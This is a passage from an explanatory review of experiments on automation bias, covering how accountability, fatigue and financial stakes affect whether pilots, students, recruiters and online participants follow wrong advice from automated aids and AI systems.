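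Radiologists' accuracy tends to fall over long shifts and overnight, but these studies don't show whether tired doctors follow a computer's wrong advice more often. A doctor who makes more mistakes at 6 a.m. would gain more from a good AI at that hour, just as hurried participants gained more in the face-matching experiment. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton called in 2019 for research on how AI and fatigue interact, but nobody seems to have published a study in 2025 or 2026 of AI use late in a shift.

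Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment could serve as a model for a study of fatigue. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists could read one such set at the start of a shift and a matching set at the end. Some images in each set could come without a suggestion, to measure how well the radiologists read unaided.

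The result might depend on which decision feels safe. In Reichenbach's simulator, the cautious choice was to check before ordering a repair, so caution protected students from the aid's mistake. In breast screening, the cautious choice is to recall the woman. If an AI marks a harmless spot, a tired radiologist could accept the mark out of caution, which would be a commission error. If the AI misses a cancer, the same caution might lead the radiologist to recall the woman anyway and avoid an omission error. Fatigue would then make one kind of automation bias more common and the other less common, and a study that counted only one kind would be misleading.

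## Students made accountable in a flight simulation

Reichenbach suggested that her sleepless students may have checked the aid more because they were afraid of making a mistake. Telling rested people that they will have to explain their decisions might make them similarly cautious. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students in their flight simulation (*Accountability and automation bias*, 2000). Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors.

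Earlier research did not guarantee this outcome. Over two decades, social psychologists had found that accountability (expecting to have to justify oneself) sometimes improves judgement, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes it worse.

### When accountability improves judgement

Much of this research came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *Accountability*, an essay from 1985, he argued that his colleagues had studied people's thinking as if nobody ever had to answer to anyone. He assumed that people everywhere have to account for their conduct and that they generally want the approval and respect of those they answer to. If so, accountable people look for a decision they can defend, and whether it is also a better decision depends on what the audience will accept.

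The timing of accountability also matters. In one of Tetlock's experiments, people read the evidence in a murder trial. Readers tend to give too much weight to whatever comes first, which psychologists call the primacy effect. Accountability reduced this effect if participants knew before they read the evidence that they would have to justify their judgement, but not if they learned it afterwards. Those who learned it afterwards had probably already formed an impression and could only defend it.

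Before she studied automation, Skitka worked with Tetlock on accountability. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, distinguished three responses to it. People who know the audience's views and have not yet committed themselves to a position tend to conform to those views, which takes little effort. People who don't know the audience's views consider more sides of the question so that they can answer whatever objections come up. People who have already committed themselves concentrate on bolstering, or finding arguments for the position they hold.

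All three could happen with an automated aid. A control room operator whose manager considers the new software infallible can satisfy the manager by following its recommendations. An operator who doesn't know the manager's view must be ready to explain either following the software or ignoring it, and the best way to prepare is to check the instruments. An operator who learns of an inquiry only after acting on a wrong recommendation will look for reasons why the recommendation seemed sensible.

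Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or amplifies bias. Adam Wilkins (2019) summarises their main conclusion in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a master's thesis at Arizona State University. He reports that, in most situations, accountability helped people most when they learned of it before deciding and did not know their audience's views. Lerner and Tetlock also concluded that it helps if the audience is interested in how people decide. Wilkins points out that people outside the laboratory often do know their audience's views, because employees usually know their managers.

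*Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agencies, found that the effect of accountability depends on a person's profession. Participants made predictions using market research. When they were accountable, research and account staff gave the research more weight, while creative staff gave it less. Both groups seem to have moved towards what people in their profession respect. Accountability also made participants more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. If the same holds for automated aids, accountability could increase overreliance in workplaces where people think highly of the software, and people would be more confident even when they were wrong.

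### Process against outcome

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared process accountability with outcome accountability in a task that required probability judgements. Participants under process accountability expected an interview about how they had reached their judgements. Those under outcome accountability learned that the researchers would compare their answers with the predictions of a statistical model, and they received bonuses for good results. The process group's probabilities were better calibrated. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 of every 100 events to which they give a 70% chance actually happen.)

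*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews this experiment among many others and gives two explanations for the advantage of process accountability. First, people who expect to be judged on their results may feel so much stress that their thinking becomes rigid, while people who expect to be judged on their method feel safe as long as they can defend it. Second, process accountability directs attention to how a good decision is made, whereas people held accountable for outcomes know they should be accurate but aren't told how.

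However, Patil and colleagues doubt that these laboratory results apply to real organisations. Participants under process accountability usually did not know which method their interviewer would approve of, so they had to think broadly. Employees often do know, because their organisation has written procedures, and they can satisfy it by following a poor procedure exactly. The two groups may also have felt differently about the researchers, because an interview about someone's reasoning suggests that it is worth hearing, while a bonus for good results does not. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's comparison has this problem, since only the process group expected an interview. Even the wording of the request can change its tone, for instance if participants are required to explain their conclusions rather than asked to.

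According to Patil and colleagues, de Langhe and colleagues found in 2011 that outcome accountability lowered performance on simple analytical tasks but raised it on tasks that require people to judge a pattern as a whole. Comparing a gauge with a message on a screen is an analytical task, so process accountability might be the better choice there. Estimating the share of tumour cells at a glance, as a pathologist might, is closer to judging a pattern.

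In another of the reviewed experiments, which resembles work with an automated aid, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave participants an explicit rule for a task in which no rule could always be right. Participants accountable for accuracy used the rule less and looked for something better. Using a poor aid less would reduce overreliance, but if the aid were more accurate than the person, using it less would lead people to overrule good advice, as Rice and Keller's unhurried participants did.

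### The experiment with accountable students

Skitka and her colleagues used the W/PANES simulation again. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes how the students had to justify their strategies and results, whereas earlier studies of accountability had asked people to justify their judgements of other people. According to Wilkins, the researcher was present and acted as an authority figure.

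Students were made accountable for different things, and accountability for either overall performance or the accuracy of decisions reduced automation bias. What they were accountable for plausibly matters because the simulation gave them several tasks at once, and checking the aid took attention from the others. Overall performance and accuracy both include the events on which the aid fails, so students who expected to answer for either had a reason to watch the gauges. A student who expected questions only about the tracking task, for example, would have had a reason to watch them less.

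Cummings reports that the accountable students also performed better on the task overall, so they did not avoid the aid's errors by neglecting everything else. But it is unclear whether accountability changed the effect of the aid or simply made students work harder at everything.

The unaided students in the 1999 experiment help to answer this for omission errors. They missed an average of only 0.18 unannounced events, so accountability could have reduced their misses by no more than that. Suppose it had reduced the aided students' average by one miss, from 2.44 to 1.44. The extra misses due to the aid would then have fallen from 2.26 to at most 1.44, so accountability would have weakened automation bias even if it also made unaided students perfect. The reduction of one miss is hypothetical, and the argument assumes that unaided students in the later experiment would have done about as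 well as those in the earlier one. It does not work for commission errors, because there is no unaided figure to compare.

### Why the errors happened

Skitka and her colleagues concluded that the two kinds of error have different causes. They attributed omission errors to lapses of vigilance in watching the instruments. They thought students made commission errors because they both failed to take other information into account and believed that the aid's judgement was better than their own.

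Accountability should reduce lapses of vigilance and failures to check information, because a student who expects questions has a reason to look at the gauges. It is less clear why it should prevent errors that come from trusting the aid. A student who sees that the gauge contradicts the aid, but thinks the aid is more likely to be right, can defend following it. In several of the W/PANES studies, though, students knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not, so they would have had trouble defending that choice in an interview. Most jobs have no instrument known to be always right. A doctor who follows an AI's reading of an X-ray against their own impression can plausibly say that the AI has the better record.

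The first W/PANES experiment had already linked errors to the feeling that the aid had taken over part of the job. After the flights, the 1999 students rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and that it did so for the map task. Skitka reported to NASA that their agreement correlated at 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors. With 39 students, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 0.14 to 0.66 for omissions and 0.44 to 0.81 for commissions, but both exclude zero.

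These correlations could mean that handing over responsibility causes errors, but there are other possible explanations. Students answered the questions at the end, so those who had followed the aid without checking may have been describing what they had done. Students who believed that the aid made their responses more accurate also made more errors, and those correlations were almost as strong (0.44 for omissions and 0.59 for commissions). Someone who thinks the aid is good will probably also let it take over, so the questionnaire cannot show which attitude matters more.

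Accountability also differs slightly from responsibility. Wilkins adopts a distinction in which responsibility is an obligation and accountability is being prepared to explain what one did. A student could feel that the aid was responsible for the gauges and still check them to have a good answer ready. The drop in errors among accountable students therefore does not prove that off-loaded responsibility caused the errors.

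Two 1996 conference papers report early results, comparing participants by how accountable they felt. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, found that students and pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, whatever the researchers tell them. The result published in 2000 is stronger because the researchers imposed the accountability. However, in *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability did not significantly change the performance of professional pilots.

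### Accountability with a poor aid

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, varied accountability and the reliability of a decision aid. Fifty-two undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task, in which a mistake can mean firing on one's own side or missing an enemy. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others. Students with the 60% aid made more identification errors than those with the 80% aid, but there was no such difference among accountable students. Shah and Bliss suggest that accountability may reduce the harm done by unreliable automation.

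This could mean that accountable students checked the aid and followed it only when it was right, or that they ignored it. Suppose a student identifies 75% of targets correctly without help. Always following the aid would lead to 40 errors per 100 targets with the 60% aid and 20 with the 80% aid. Always ignoring it would lead to 25 errors with either, so the quality of the aid would no longer make a difference. Ignoring the aid would prevent 15 errors with the poor one and add five with the better one. To tell careful use from disuse, researchers would have to look separately at the cases where the aid was right and those where it was wrong, or add a group without an aid.

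The experiment was also small. If Shah and Bliss divided the students evenly, each combination of accountability and reliability had 13. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which is a very large effect in psychology. For the same chance of detecting that accountability changed the effect of reliability, the change would have to be about 1.6 standard deviations, because that test compares two differences. The lack of a significant difference among accountable students is therefore weak evidence that they did equally well with both aids.

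### Accountability without an authority figure

The flight experiment is hard to apply to a workplace because a researcher was present as an authority figure. People tend to comply with an authority who is in the room, and a manager cannot supervise every operator in person. Wilkins therefore tested whether accountability still works when nobody in the room appears to have authority.

His participants ran a simulated hospital for 16 minutes while a computer agent ran a second one. They assigned patients, doctors, nurses and surgeons to treatment rooms, and each hospital scored one point per patient treated. One type of patient needed a doctor and a nurse for 45 seconds, and the other needed a surgeon and a nurse for 60 seconds. The workload shifted every four minutes, so that one hospital was busy while the other was quiet. Participants could lend staff to the agent, which lent staff back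 about as readily as they did.

Wilkins excluded one of the 41 participants because of a recording failure, leaving 20 in each group. Both groups learned the task from slides. The accountable group read on one slide that they would have to justify their strategies to an expert in an interview at the end. Wilkins told the other group that a broken hard drive prevented him from collecting data, and left an unplugged drive next to the computer to make the story believable. He posed as an assistant who knew little about the study.

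| Average per participant | Accountable | Not accountable | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 | < 0.01 |
| Patients treated by the agent | 57.95 | 53.2 | 0.012 |
| Patients treated by the participant | 79.6 | 82.6 | < 0.01 |
| Patients treated in both hospitals | 137.55 | 135.8 | 0.34 |

Accountable participants lent more staff, so the agent treated more patients and the participants treated fewer. The total was about the same, with a difference of 1.75 patients (95% confidence interval roughly −2 to 5), so accountability may have slightly raised or lowered it. Wilkins ran 11 significance tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, which makes chance findings more likely. The differences in lending and in the participants' own scores would remain significant after a strict correction, but the difference in the agent's score would not. However, the three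 results aren't independent, since lending a nurse directly lowers the participant's score and can raise the agent's.

The experiment shows that one sentence on a slide can change how people work with a machine. It doesn't show whether accountability reduces automation bias, because the agent gave no recommendations for participants to follow or reject. Accountable participants may have lent more staff because they cared more about the whole system, as Wilkins suggests, or because they expected lending to be easier to justify than keeping all their staff. The second explanation would resemble Tetlock's conformity.

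Students in the control group, who were told that nobody was recording their work, may have thought their effort was wasted, as well as feeling unaccountable. However, they treated more patients in their own hospital than the accountable group did, so they had not stopped trying. The on-screen scores may have been enough to motivate them.

Wilkins also asked participants how prepared they felt to justify their decisions to an interviewer. The accountable group rated themselves slightly lower than the others (5.55 against 5.95 out of 7), a difference that could easily be due to chance. This question could not confirm that the treatment worked, because feeling prepared for an interview is different from expecting one. Participants who thought no record existed may have felt well prepared because nothing could contradict them. The two groups rated their workload similarly.

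León, Chiou and Wilkins later published what appears to be the same experiment in a journal, as *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (2021). They add that the accountable participants took longer to make decisions. Under a deadline, that extra time might not be available.

The studies also did not entirely lack an authority figure. Participants expected an expert to question them within the hour, which is closer supervision than most employees have. Nobody in these studies had to stay accountable for long, and Wilkins notes that we don't know how quickly the effect fades. An upcoming interview can keep a student alert for an hour, but an operator who hears the same announcement of an interview every morning and never has to explain anything may stop believing it.

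### Accuracy and the way people check

In Skitka's experiment, students made fewer errors when they had to answer for accuracy or overall performance. Unlike Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, Skitka did not compare process accountability with outcome accountability. The students expected to justify both their strategies and their results, so we can't tell which expectation reduced errors.

The difference matters because an accurate aid makes it hard to detect people who don't check. In the 1999 version of the simulation, the aid gave 94 directives, of which six were wrong. A student who followed all of them without checking would have been right 94% of the time. A supervisor who judged only the results would find fault with that student six times, instead of the 94 times that judging the method would warrant. The gap grows as the aid improves. If the aid were wrong once in 1,000 directives, a supervisor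 who looked only at results might wait months for the first sign that an operator had stopped checking.

Outcome accountability can give people a good reason not to check. If an operator is judged on both speed and correct decisions, and the aid is right far more often than a hurried person, accepting its recommendations may be the best policy. Process accountability avoids this by requiring people to explain how they checked, even when the aid turns out to be right. But it takes time, which is worthwhile only if a mistake would be serious enough.

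Process accountability could also fail if people learn what counts as an acceptable method. A student who expects to be asked "Did you look at the gauge?" can glance at it without taking in the reading and still satisfy the interviewer. Many of Lyell's students looked up the medicine behind a false alert and still left it out, and they could truthfully have told an interviewer that they had checked. It would be better to ask what the reference said about the medicine and why it did or did not change their decision.

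## Airline pilots and recruiters told that they are responsible

Skitka's students made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. In a simulator study run at about the same time and published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick found no significant effect of accountability on airline pilots' performance.

The pilots flew airliners with a "glass cockpit", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. In the simulator, the researchers made the automation fail at certain points, where pilots could make either an omission error or a commission error, depending on the failure.

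### The false engine fire

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials with pilots that were probably part of this study. The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers programmed the engine indication and crew alerting system (EICAS), which warns of faults, to announce an engine fire when there was none. Before the flights, they had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

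Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They made the error even though they knew the right procedure and where to look.

Urgency is one possible reason. An airliner can keep flying with one engine shut down, while a real fire could destroy it, so a pilot might reasonably choose to risk shutting down a healthy engine. But the pilots did not take that view when they answered the questionnaire. Aviation Today suggests another reason, which is that pilots who have not been following events closely may assume that they have missed something rather than that the computer is wrong.

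Every pilot in these trials had the warning system, so the trials cannot show how many would have shut down the engine without it. The near-universal error could partly reflect how alarming a fire warning is. In a separate study by other researchers, which Aviation Today also mentions, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the state of the aircraft automatically. If the shutdown was equally mistaken in both cases, automation added about 50 percentage points to the error rate.

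When pilots in the 1998 study described how they had reached their decisions, they also tended to recall cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. A pilot who had shut down an engine because of a message might, for example, remember a second sign of fire. Either the pilot never looked and later filled the gap, or the pilot looked and thought they saw what the message had led them to expect. Both fit explanations that Skitka had proposed for commission errors, and we cannot tell from a pilot's own account which is right.

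### Pilots who felt accountable

The engine fire could hardly have shown an effect of accountability, because if nearly every pilot made the error, the accountable pilots must have made it almost as often as the others. Any benefit would have to appear in the other failures, but the researchers found no significant difference in overall performance.

Some pilots reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation, whether or not the researchers had asked them to be. Mosier and her colleagues called this an internalised perception of accountability. Pilots who had it were significantly more likely to check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors. The researchers saw the same pattern among the students in the parallel experiment.

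As with the students, this comparison can't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because pilots who feel accountable may also differ from others in training, habits or temperament. Checking could also have made pilots feel accountable. If they answered after the flight, as they did for the questions about engine fires, those who had caught a failure had just seen evidence of their own diligence, while those who had missed several may have been inclined to regard the automation as responsible. The same group of pilots misremembered the cues behind their decisions, so their reports of how they felt during the flight may be no more reliable.

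The researchers made the comparison after their planned test had produced no result. A questionnaire offers many ways to divide people into groups, and if researchers try enough of them, one will usually separate good performers from bad ones by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because students and pilots showed the same pattern, but that doesn't rule out the other explanations, which would apply to both samples.

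A common explanation for the failure of the planned test is that professionals already feel accountable. An airline pilot answers to an employer, a regulator and passengers, so being told by a researcher that they are accountable adds little. Taking part in an experiment may make anyone feel accountable. According to Kupfer and colleagues, whose work on recruiting is described below, Skitka's team found accountability hard to manipulate because participants expect researchers to evaluate them anyway.

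However, some pilots did not report feeling accountable, and they made more errors, so they had room to improve. It seems more likely that the researchers' demands did not change how those pilots felt. A professional's sense of accountability may come from years of training and practice, and if so, one announcement before a simulated flight would not change it much. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring pilots' sense of accountability before the flight, imposing accountability on a random half of them, and seeing whether those who started with the weakest sense of it checked more.

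### A recruiting dashboard with built-in errors

Employers who install AI systems often tell staff in writing that the final decision is up to them. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues tested a message of this kind in *Check the box!* (2023). They asked people at an Austrian university to choose job applicants with the help of a dashboard and varied what participants read beforehand.

The researchers analysed data from 93 participants, 90% of whom were full-time students, mostly of psychology. Their average age was 23, and ten had some experience in human resources. They imagined they were professional recruiters filling two positions, the head of a marketing department and the branch manager of a psychosocial facility. For each position, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants and rank them.

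The dashboard opened with an overview of all ten applicants and a rating of how well each suited the job. Clicking on an applicant opened a profile, which linked to detail pages on education, abilities and personality. From there, participants could open a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot about his or her personality.

The researchers built three wrong ratings into the dashboard for each position. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". These errors were visible only in the profiles and their detail pages, not in the overview.

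The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. All three read how the dashboard worked, and the first read nothing more. The second also read how the AI had extracted and compared the applicants' information, a warning that similar systems had made errors, and advice to check all relevant information before deciding. The third read about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. They also read that they had to verify the dashboard's assessment, were responsible for the decision, and would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

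The software recorded which pages each participant opened and for how long. The table gives some of the averages.

| Average per participant | No added message | Error message | Responsibility message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing job: profiles opened | 7.43 | 8.12 | 7.44 |
| Marketing job: detail pages opened | 8.32 | 15.18 | 10.47 |
| Marketing job: suitable applicants chosen, of 5 | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
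| Branch manager job: profiles opened | 8.25 | 8.58 | 8.22 |
| Branch manager job: detail pages opened | 8.43 | 14.76 | 9.91 |
| Branch manager job: suitable applicants chosen, of 5 | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

### The effects of the two messages

People who read the error message opened about seven more detail pages for the marketing job than people who read no added message (p = 0.03). For the branch manager job, the gap was almost as large but not statistically significant. The only material the error group used significantly more for that job was the chatbot transcripts, which could not reveal the built-in errors.

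The error message did not increase every measure of checking. For the marketing job, the error group spent an average of 121 seconds on the applicants' profiles, compared with 234 seconds for the group with no added message. The gap is so large that 121 may be a misprint, but the error group also spent less time on the profiles for the other job (244 seconds against 285). They may have skimmed the profiles and gone straight to the details.

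The responsibility message made no significant difference to any measure of checking. For the marketing job, people who read it opened 2.15 more detail pages than people who read no added message, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more. The gain from the error message, 6.86 pages, lies inside that interval, so the responsibility message could have worked equally well. A rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the difference between the two messages, so the evidence that a warning about errors works better than a reminder of responsibility is suggestive at most.

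Participants who saw no added message opened an average of 7.43 profiles for the marketing job, with a standard deviation of 4.11. If repeat visits do not count, each participant opened between zero and ten profiles, and the largest possible standard deviation for that average is about 4.4. With this average, a standard deviation so close to the maximum occurs only when most people open nearly all the profiles and most of the rest open almost none. About a quarter of these participants therefore seem to have relied on the overview.

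To reduce overreliance, a message would have to change the behavior of the quarter who opened almost no profiles. The responsibility message apparently did not, because the average and the spread were almost the same among people who read it. In the error group, the share who opened almost no profiles may have been closer to a fifth, a difference of about two people. The researchers had also excluded four people who were unusually fast on both tasks and had probably checked least. Because there were so few non-checkers, these exclusions could have shifted the comparison in either direction.

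Neither message led to better choices. Participants picked more than four of the five suitable applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. Kupfer and colleagues consider the task rather simple and point out that real recruiters face longer lists of applicants. Every participant had the dashboard, so the experiment can't show how many unsuitable choices the wrong ratings caused.

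People who opened more profiles and detail pages chose better. The number of detail pages opened correlated at 0.49 with the number of suitable applicants chosen for the marketing job, and at 0.34 for the other job. But the error group opened many more detail pages and did not choose significantly better. Similarly, although the pilots who checked more made fewer errors, making the other pilots check more might not have reduced their errors by the same amount.

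The error group did rate its own decisions higher than the group with no added message (4.26 against 3.72 out of 5). But two of the four statements in this rating were about checking, including one about accepting the dashboard's assessments without checking them, so the higher rating may mostly reflect the extra checking that participants remembered. An employer who used such ratings to judge a warning would overestimate how much it had helped.

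### Why the responsibility message had little effect

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the message made people responsible for the outcome of the decision, whereas earlier research had found benefits when people were responsible for the process. This fits part of the message, where participants read that they were responsible for the selection decision. But they also read that they had to verify the dashboard's assessment and would have to answer questions about their reasoning, which is process accountability. Perhaps participants paid more attention to the legal language than to the mention of questions.

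They may also have expected an evaluation anyway, as the researchers suggest. To test whether the message had worked, the researchers asked participants whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the GDPR. People who had read the responsibility message agreed more (3.50 out of 5) than people with no added message (2.64). However, only the first group had read about the GDPR during the experiment, so part of the gap may come from remembering the text. The question also combined a feeling with a claim about behaviour, and the recorded clicks did not clearly support that claim.

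Requiring people to check gives them no reason to think that checking will reveal anything. Another of Skitka's flight simulation experiments, with 144 students, is consistent with this. One group was told that they could verify the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and a second group that they must. A third group was also told that they must verify, and was taught about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Out of six wrong directives, the groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 respectively. The instruction to verify made no significant difference by itself. Explaining the errors significantly reduced the number of wrong directives followed, but had no effect on omission errors.

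Experiencing a failure may persuade people more than being told about one. Kupfer and colleagues cite studies of process control in which people who encountered system errors during training checked the system more afterwards. They suggest that employers could deliberately insert errors into such systems and point out the ones that staff miss. They also recommend repeating warnings regularly, because people tend to stop expecting errors when a system has worked well for a long time.

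Kupfer and colleagues submitted their paper in December 2022 and used a dashboard that displayed fixed ratings and charts. Participants could not ask it why it ranked one applicant above another. An AI assistant that can justify its ranking in conversation might make people feel that they have checked the recommendation when they have only heard arguments for it. A message about responsibility might work differently with such an assistant.

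### An announced interview and a written reminder

People who are told they will be interviewed expect a particular person to ask, at a known time, about what they did. They can prepare only while they are working, by looking at the information the interviewer may ask about. People who are reminded that they are responsible expect blame if a decision turns out badly and someone traces it back to them. If both seem unlikely, the reminder gives them little reason to change how they work.

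In recruiting, such tracing is unlikely when the error leads to a rejection. If a recruiter invites an overrated applicant, the missing qualification will probably come out at the job interview. But if the recruiter rejects the underrated applicant with the "Magister" title, the employer never meets that person and has nothing to compare the decision with. As Kupfer and colleagues point out, the applicant could challenge the rejection on the grounds that no human had properly reviewed it. But the applicant would first have to suspect this.

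Kupfer's responsibility message said that questions would follow but did not mention an interviewer. The participants sat at computers in a room for up to six people, and most were psychology students, who may well have expected just another questionnaire. In the end, nobody had to justify anything. Wilkins also announced accountability in writing, but he told participants to expect an interview with an expert, and they did change how they worked. The difference suggests that the content of an announcement matters more than whether people read or hear it, although the two experiments measured different behaviour.

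A direct comparison would give all participants the same dashboard but different notices. Some would read only that they are responsible, others that they will fill in a questionnaire about their reasoning, and others that an expert will interview them. A control group would get no notice. The task would need to be harder than Kupfer's, so that better checking could lead to better choices, and the sample would need to be large enough to include many people who would otherwise open no profiles.

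The pilots' false memories show a weakness of interviews. A pilot who sincerely but falsely remembers a second sign of fire will give an interviewer a convincing account of careful checking. The interviewer therefore needs a record of what the person actually looked at. Kupfer's software kept such a record, so an interviewer could have asked participants why they had rejected an applicant without opening the profile.

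## Higher stakes and outside audiences

Kupfer's participants read that they were responsible for choosing job applicants, but a bad choice cost them nothing. Researchers can also tie money to each decision, so that mistakes are expensive. This is a form of outcome accountability, but unlike an interview, it involves no audience. Three recent experiments put money at risk for people who received AI advice, and their results differ.

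### Fake hotel reviews

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, first reported that people used AI advice more appropriately when the stakes were high. In a new version issued in August 2025, based on a new experiment, they no longer claimed a consistent benefit and reported that the effect depended on how the AI explained its advice.

The 302 participants, recruited online, judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. People judge about 55% of these reviews correctly, little better than guessing. Each participant gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict and could then change the answer. The researchers chose 24 reviews so that the AI was right on half of them, and did not tell participants how accurate the AI was. One group saw only the verdict. Another also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the verdict, and a third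 read a short justification written by ChatGPT.

For some reviews, participants earned 50 cents for a right answer. For others, they also lost 80 cents for a wrong one. Someone who is right 55% of the time earns an average of 27.5 cents per review under the first rule and loses 8.5 cents under the second. (A guaranteed wage of $20 an hour softened the loss.)

The risk of losing money made participants spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Haduong and Smith measured how often participants took good advice, by switching from a wrong first answer when the AI was right, and how often they resisted bad advice, by keeping a right first answer when the AI was wrong. When the advice came with highlighted words, the risk of loss led participants to take good advice more often but did not change how often they resisted bad advice. When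 it came with ChatGPT's justifications, the risk led them to take good advice about 5% less often and resist bad advice about 8% less often. When it came with no explanation, the risk led them to resist bad advice 6% less often.

Haduong and Smith suspect that the risk of loss made people sceptical of ChatGPT's generic justifications. That would explain why people accepted good advice less often, but not why they gave in to bad advice more often. The justifications could not help them tell good advice from bad, because ChatGPT wrote one for whatever verdict it was given.

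These changes are too small to support much explanation. Each participant saw only four reviews with wrong advice under each payment rule, and probably answered about two of them correctly at first. A group of 100 people would therefore have roughly 220 chances to resist bad advice under each rule, which gives the difference a standard error of four or five percentage points. The researchers also tested a 30-second time limit, which did clearer harm. In the ChatGPT group, it significantly reduced both the use of good advice and resistance to bad advice, although people needed only 20 seconds on average.

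### Invented X-rays

In *Raising the Stakes* (2026; earlier version March 2025), Johnson expected higher stakes to make people more critical of an AI's advice but found signs of the opposite. He analysed data from 52 participants, who judged from X-rays whether imaginary creatures made of eight blocks had a bone disease. A creature was ill if it had at least two listed symptoms, such as an abnormal posture or bone shape. Participants studied a tutorial, which they could keep, and practised on 20 X-rays with the correct answers. They then diagnosed 40 X-rays alone and the same 40 again with the AI's recommendations, 28 of which were right.

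Johnson changed both the money and the story. Participants in the low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and that they would earn a bonus of £1.50, which would shrink if fewer than 75% of their diagnoses were right and disappear at 60%. Those in the high-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive. Their bonus was £4.50, but it would shrink below 90% and disappear at 75%. (In the end, everyone received £4.50.)

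Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right 70% of the time, earning about £1 in the low-stakes group and nothing in the high-stakes group. The high-stakes group therefore had a better reason to look for the AI's mistakes. They took longer over their diagnoses than the low-stakes group but accepted more of the wrong recommendations.

The difference in overreliance was barely statistically significant. Johnson reports an effect size of 0.27, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05 in a sample of this size. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or trust. When participants had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, the typical participant kept the right answer 42% of the time under low stakes and 33% under high stakes (p = 0.054). With several measures and 52 people, one result near the threshold could easily be due to chance.

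The round without the AI is a strength of the design because it shows that the higher stakes did not simply make people worse at diagnosis. The two groups did equally well on the same X-rays when they worked alone. However, Johnson did not test whether the change from the first round to the second differed between the groups. It is also unclear how well the treatment worked. Both groups gave the importance of the diagnoses a median rating of 5 out of 5, and only the longer decision times suggest that the high-stakes group felt more pressure.

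Johnson also concludes that people in the high-stakes group deferred to wrong advice more the longer they thought, but his figures show only that extra time did not help them. In the low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer roughly tripled the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice (an odds ratio of 3.09). For the high-stakes group, the model multiplies that ratio by 0.32, which gives 0.99, or essentially no effect.

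### Saying "I don't know"

Participants in both of those experiments had to give an answer, but those in Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, could decline. Five experiments with 3,132 people in total used the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always answered wrongly, so that relying on it could not be a sensible way to get the right answer.

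In the first two experiments, which had no stakes, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments varied both the AI and the stakes. When there were stakes, participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Studies 3 and 4 showed a reminder of this rule with every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, while in the other experiments participants had to request it.

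The table shows percentages of questions, first without stakes and then with stakes. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two percentages.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no AI | 17 → 21 | 28 → 33 | 55 → 46 |
| Study 2, AI on request | 1 → 2 | 10 → 17 | 89 → 81 |
| Study 3, no AI | 32 → 41 | 28 → 27 | 40 → 32 |
| Study 3, AI on request | 2 → 8 | 11 → 16 | 87 → 76 |
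| Study 4, no AI | 35 → 39 | 27 → 27 | 38 → 34 |
| Study 4, AI shown automatically | 1 → 7 | 7 → 14 | 92 → 79 |

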